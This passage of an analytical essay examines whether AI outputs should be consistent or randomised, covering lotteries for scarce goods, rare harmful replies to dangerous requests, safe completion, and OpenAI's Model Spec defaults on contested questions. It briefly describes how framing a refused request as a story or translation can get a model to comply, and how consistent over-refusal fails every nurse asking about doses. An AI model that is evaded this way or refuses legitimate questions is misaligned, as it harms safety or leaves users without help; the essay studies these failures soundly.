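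Jain, Creel and Wilson go further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They draw on the philosopher John Broome's argument that when several people have a claim to something only one can receive, a lottery respects the losers' claims by giving each of them a chance. Always choosing the same candidates also prevents decision-makers from learning how the others would have done, much as preference data can't show that users want a condolence no labeller saw.

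This argument is convincing when goods are scarce and claims are nearly equal. It conflicts less with the principle of like treatment than it seems to, because a fair lottery gives people with equal claims equal chances. But the argument doesn't justify leaving the decision to a model's random sampling. Nobody sets the odds of that sampling openly, and they could depend on an applicant's name. An employer who wants a lottery should have the model assess everyone consistently, then draw lots among the candidates whose scores are too close to separate. The judge's coin toss was different because the claims in a custody dispute aren't interchangeable, and the court had a duty to decide what was right for the child.

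Organisations can also avoid monoculture without randomising. If each employer consistently applied a different rule, each would treat its own applicants alike, and someone underrated by one rule would have a chance elsewhere. Similarly, a user who gets a second opinion from another chatbot benefits if the two models differ, but gains nothing from either being inconsistent.

### Dangerous requests

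Some users ask for information that a model should never give, such as working instructions for a weapon. A model that gives a harmful reply to one in 100,000 of these requests will give about ten harmful replies if it receives a million of them. The table shows how this number changes with the failure rate, and how likely a single user is to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, assuming that each attempt is independent.

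| Rate of harmful replies | Expected number in a million requests | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01% |

Such rare failures are difficult to detect. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a test with 10,000 dangerous requests would find no failures about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 requests without a single harmful reply. Measures of variety don't help either. If each reply is counted only as harmful or safe, this model has an output entropy of about 0.0002 bits, which is collapsed by any reasonable standard, yet it still produces the ten harmful replies.

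Varying refusals also lacks the benefit that variety can have elsewhere. A religious condolence sent at random might reach someone who wanted it. But a vaccine researcher with a legitimate reason to ask a dangerous question would get an answer once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely to help, and anyone else who asked would have the same chance. If some users should have access, the model needs evidence of who they are.

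The drawback of consistent refusal is that a model that mistakes one nurse's question about fatal doses for a threat will make the same mistake with every nurse. Dhingra describes a better remedy than answering a few of them at random. In this approach, called safe completion, the model leaves out the details that could enable harm but still helps with what the user is trying to do. The nurse might get the warning signs of an overdose and the number of a poison centre.

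Refusals must also be consistent across different wordings of a request. Dhingra says a model should keep to its limits when users paraphrase a request, translate it or present it as role-play. A model could always refuse a plain request but always comply when the same request appears inside a story. Its output entropy would be zero for both prompts, yet anyone who learned the trick could get around the refusal. Randomising the answers would hardly help, since an attacker could try again.

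All this applies only to whether the reply contains the harmful information. A refusal can be brief or sympathetic, and can differ between users, without making anyone less safe.

### OpenAI's default for contested questions

Contested political and moral questions fall between these cases and matters of taste. They have no agreed correct answer, but the advice may influence many people. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which announced a revision of the Model Spec in February 2025, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions that don't promote any agenda.

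OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that a model's instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it seems to be what they want to hear.

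OpenAI's rewritten rulebook drops most of the detailed rules about style and has the model suit its style to what people prefer. OpenAI therefore lets the wording adapt much more freely than the substance. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. On contested questions, this means the model is objective by default but can be steered on request.

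Krügel and colleagues' results support this policy to some extent. If people tend to follow whatever moral advice they get, a model that guesses a user's opinion and endorses it could strengthen an opinion the user has hardly examined. But under the Spec, models should also use past conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer. The two instructions are compatible in easy cases. A user who mentions a funeral Mass gives the model good reason to include a prayer in its condolences, but not to assume that the user wants only the Catholic view of assisted dying. The right response is less obvious if the same user asks whether to forgive an estranged brother, because religious advice might be what would help or only what the user expects to hear.

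*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Spec tells a model to cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and to ask for clarification as needed. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for questions of value, where the hard part is often deciding whether a detail about the user should change the answer.

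The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says they "do not yet fully reflect" it. Telling a model to be objective may also have little effect on its answers to everyday prompts like those in the five-country survey, where neither the user nor the developer is likely to notice that the answer takes a side.
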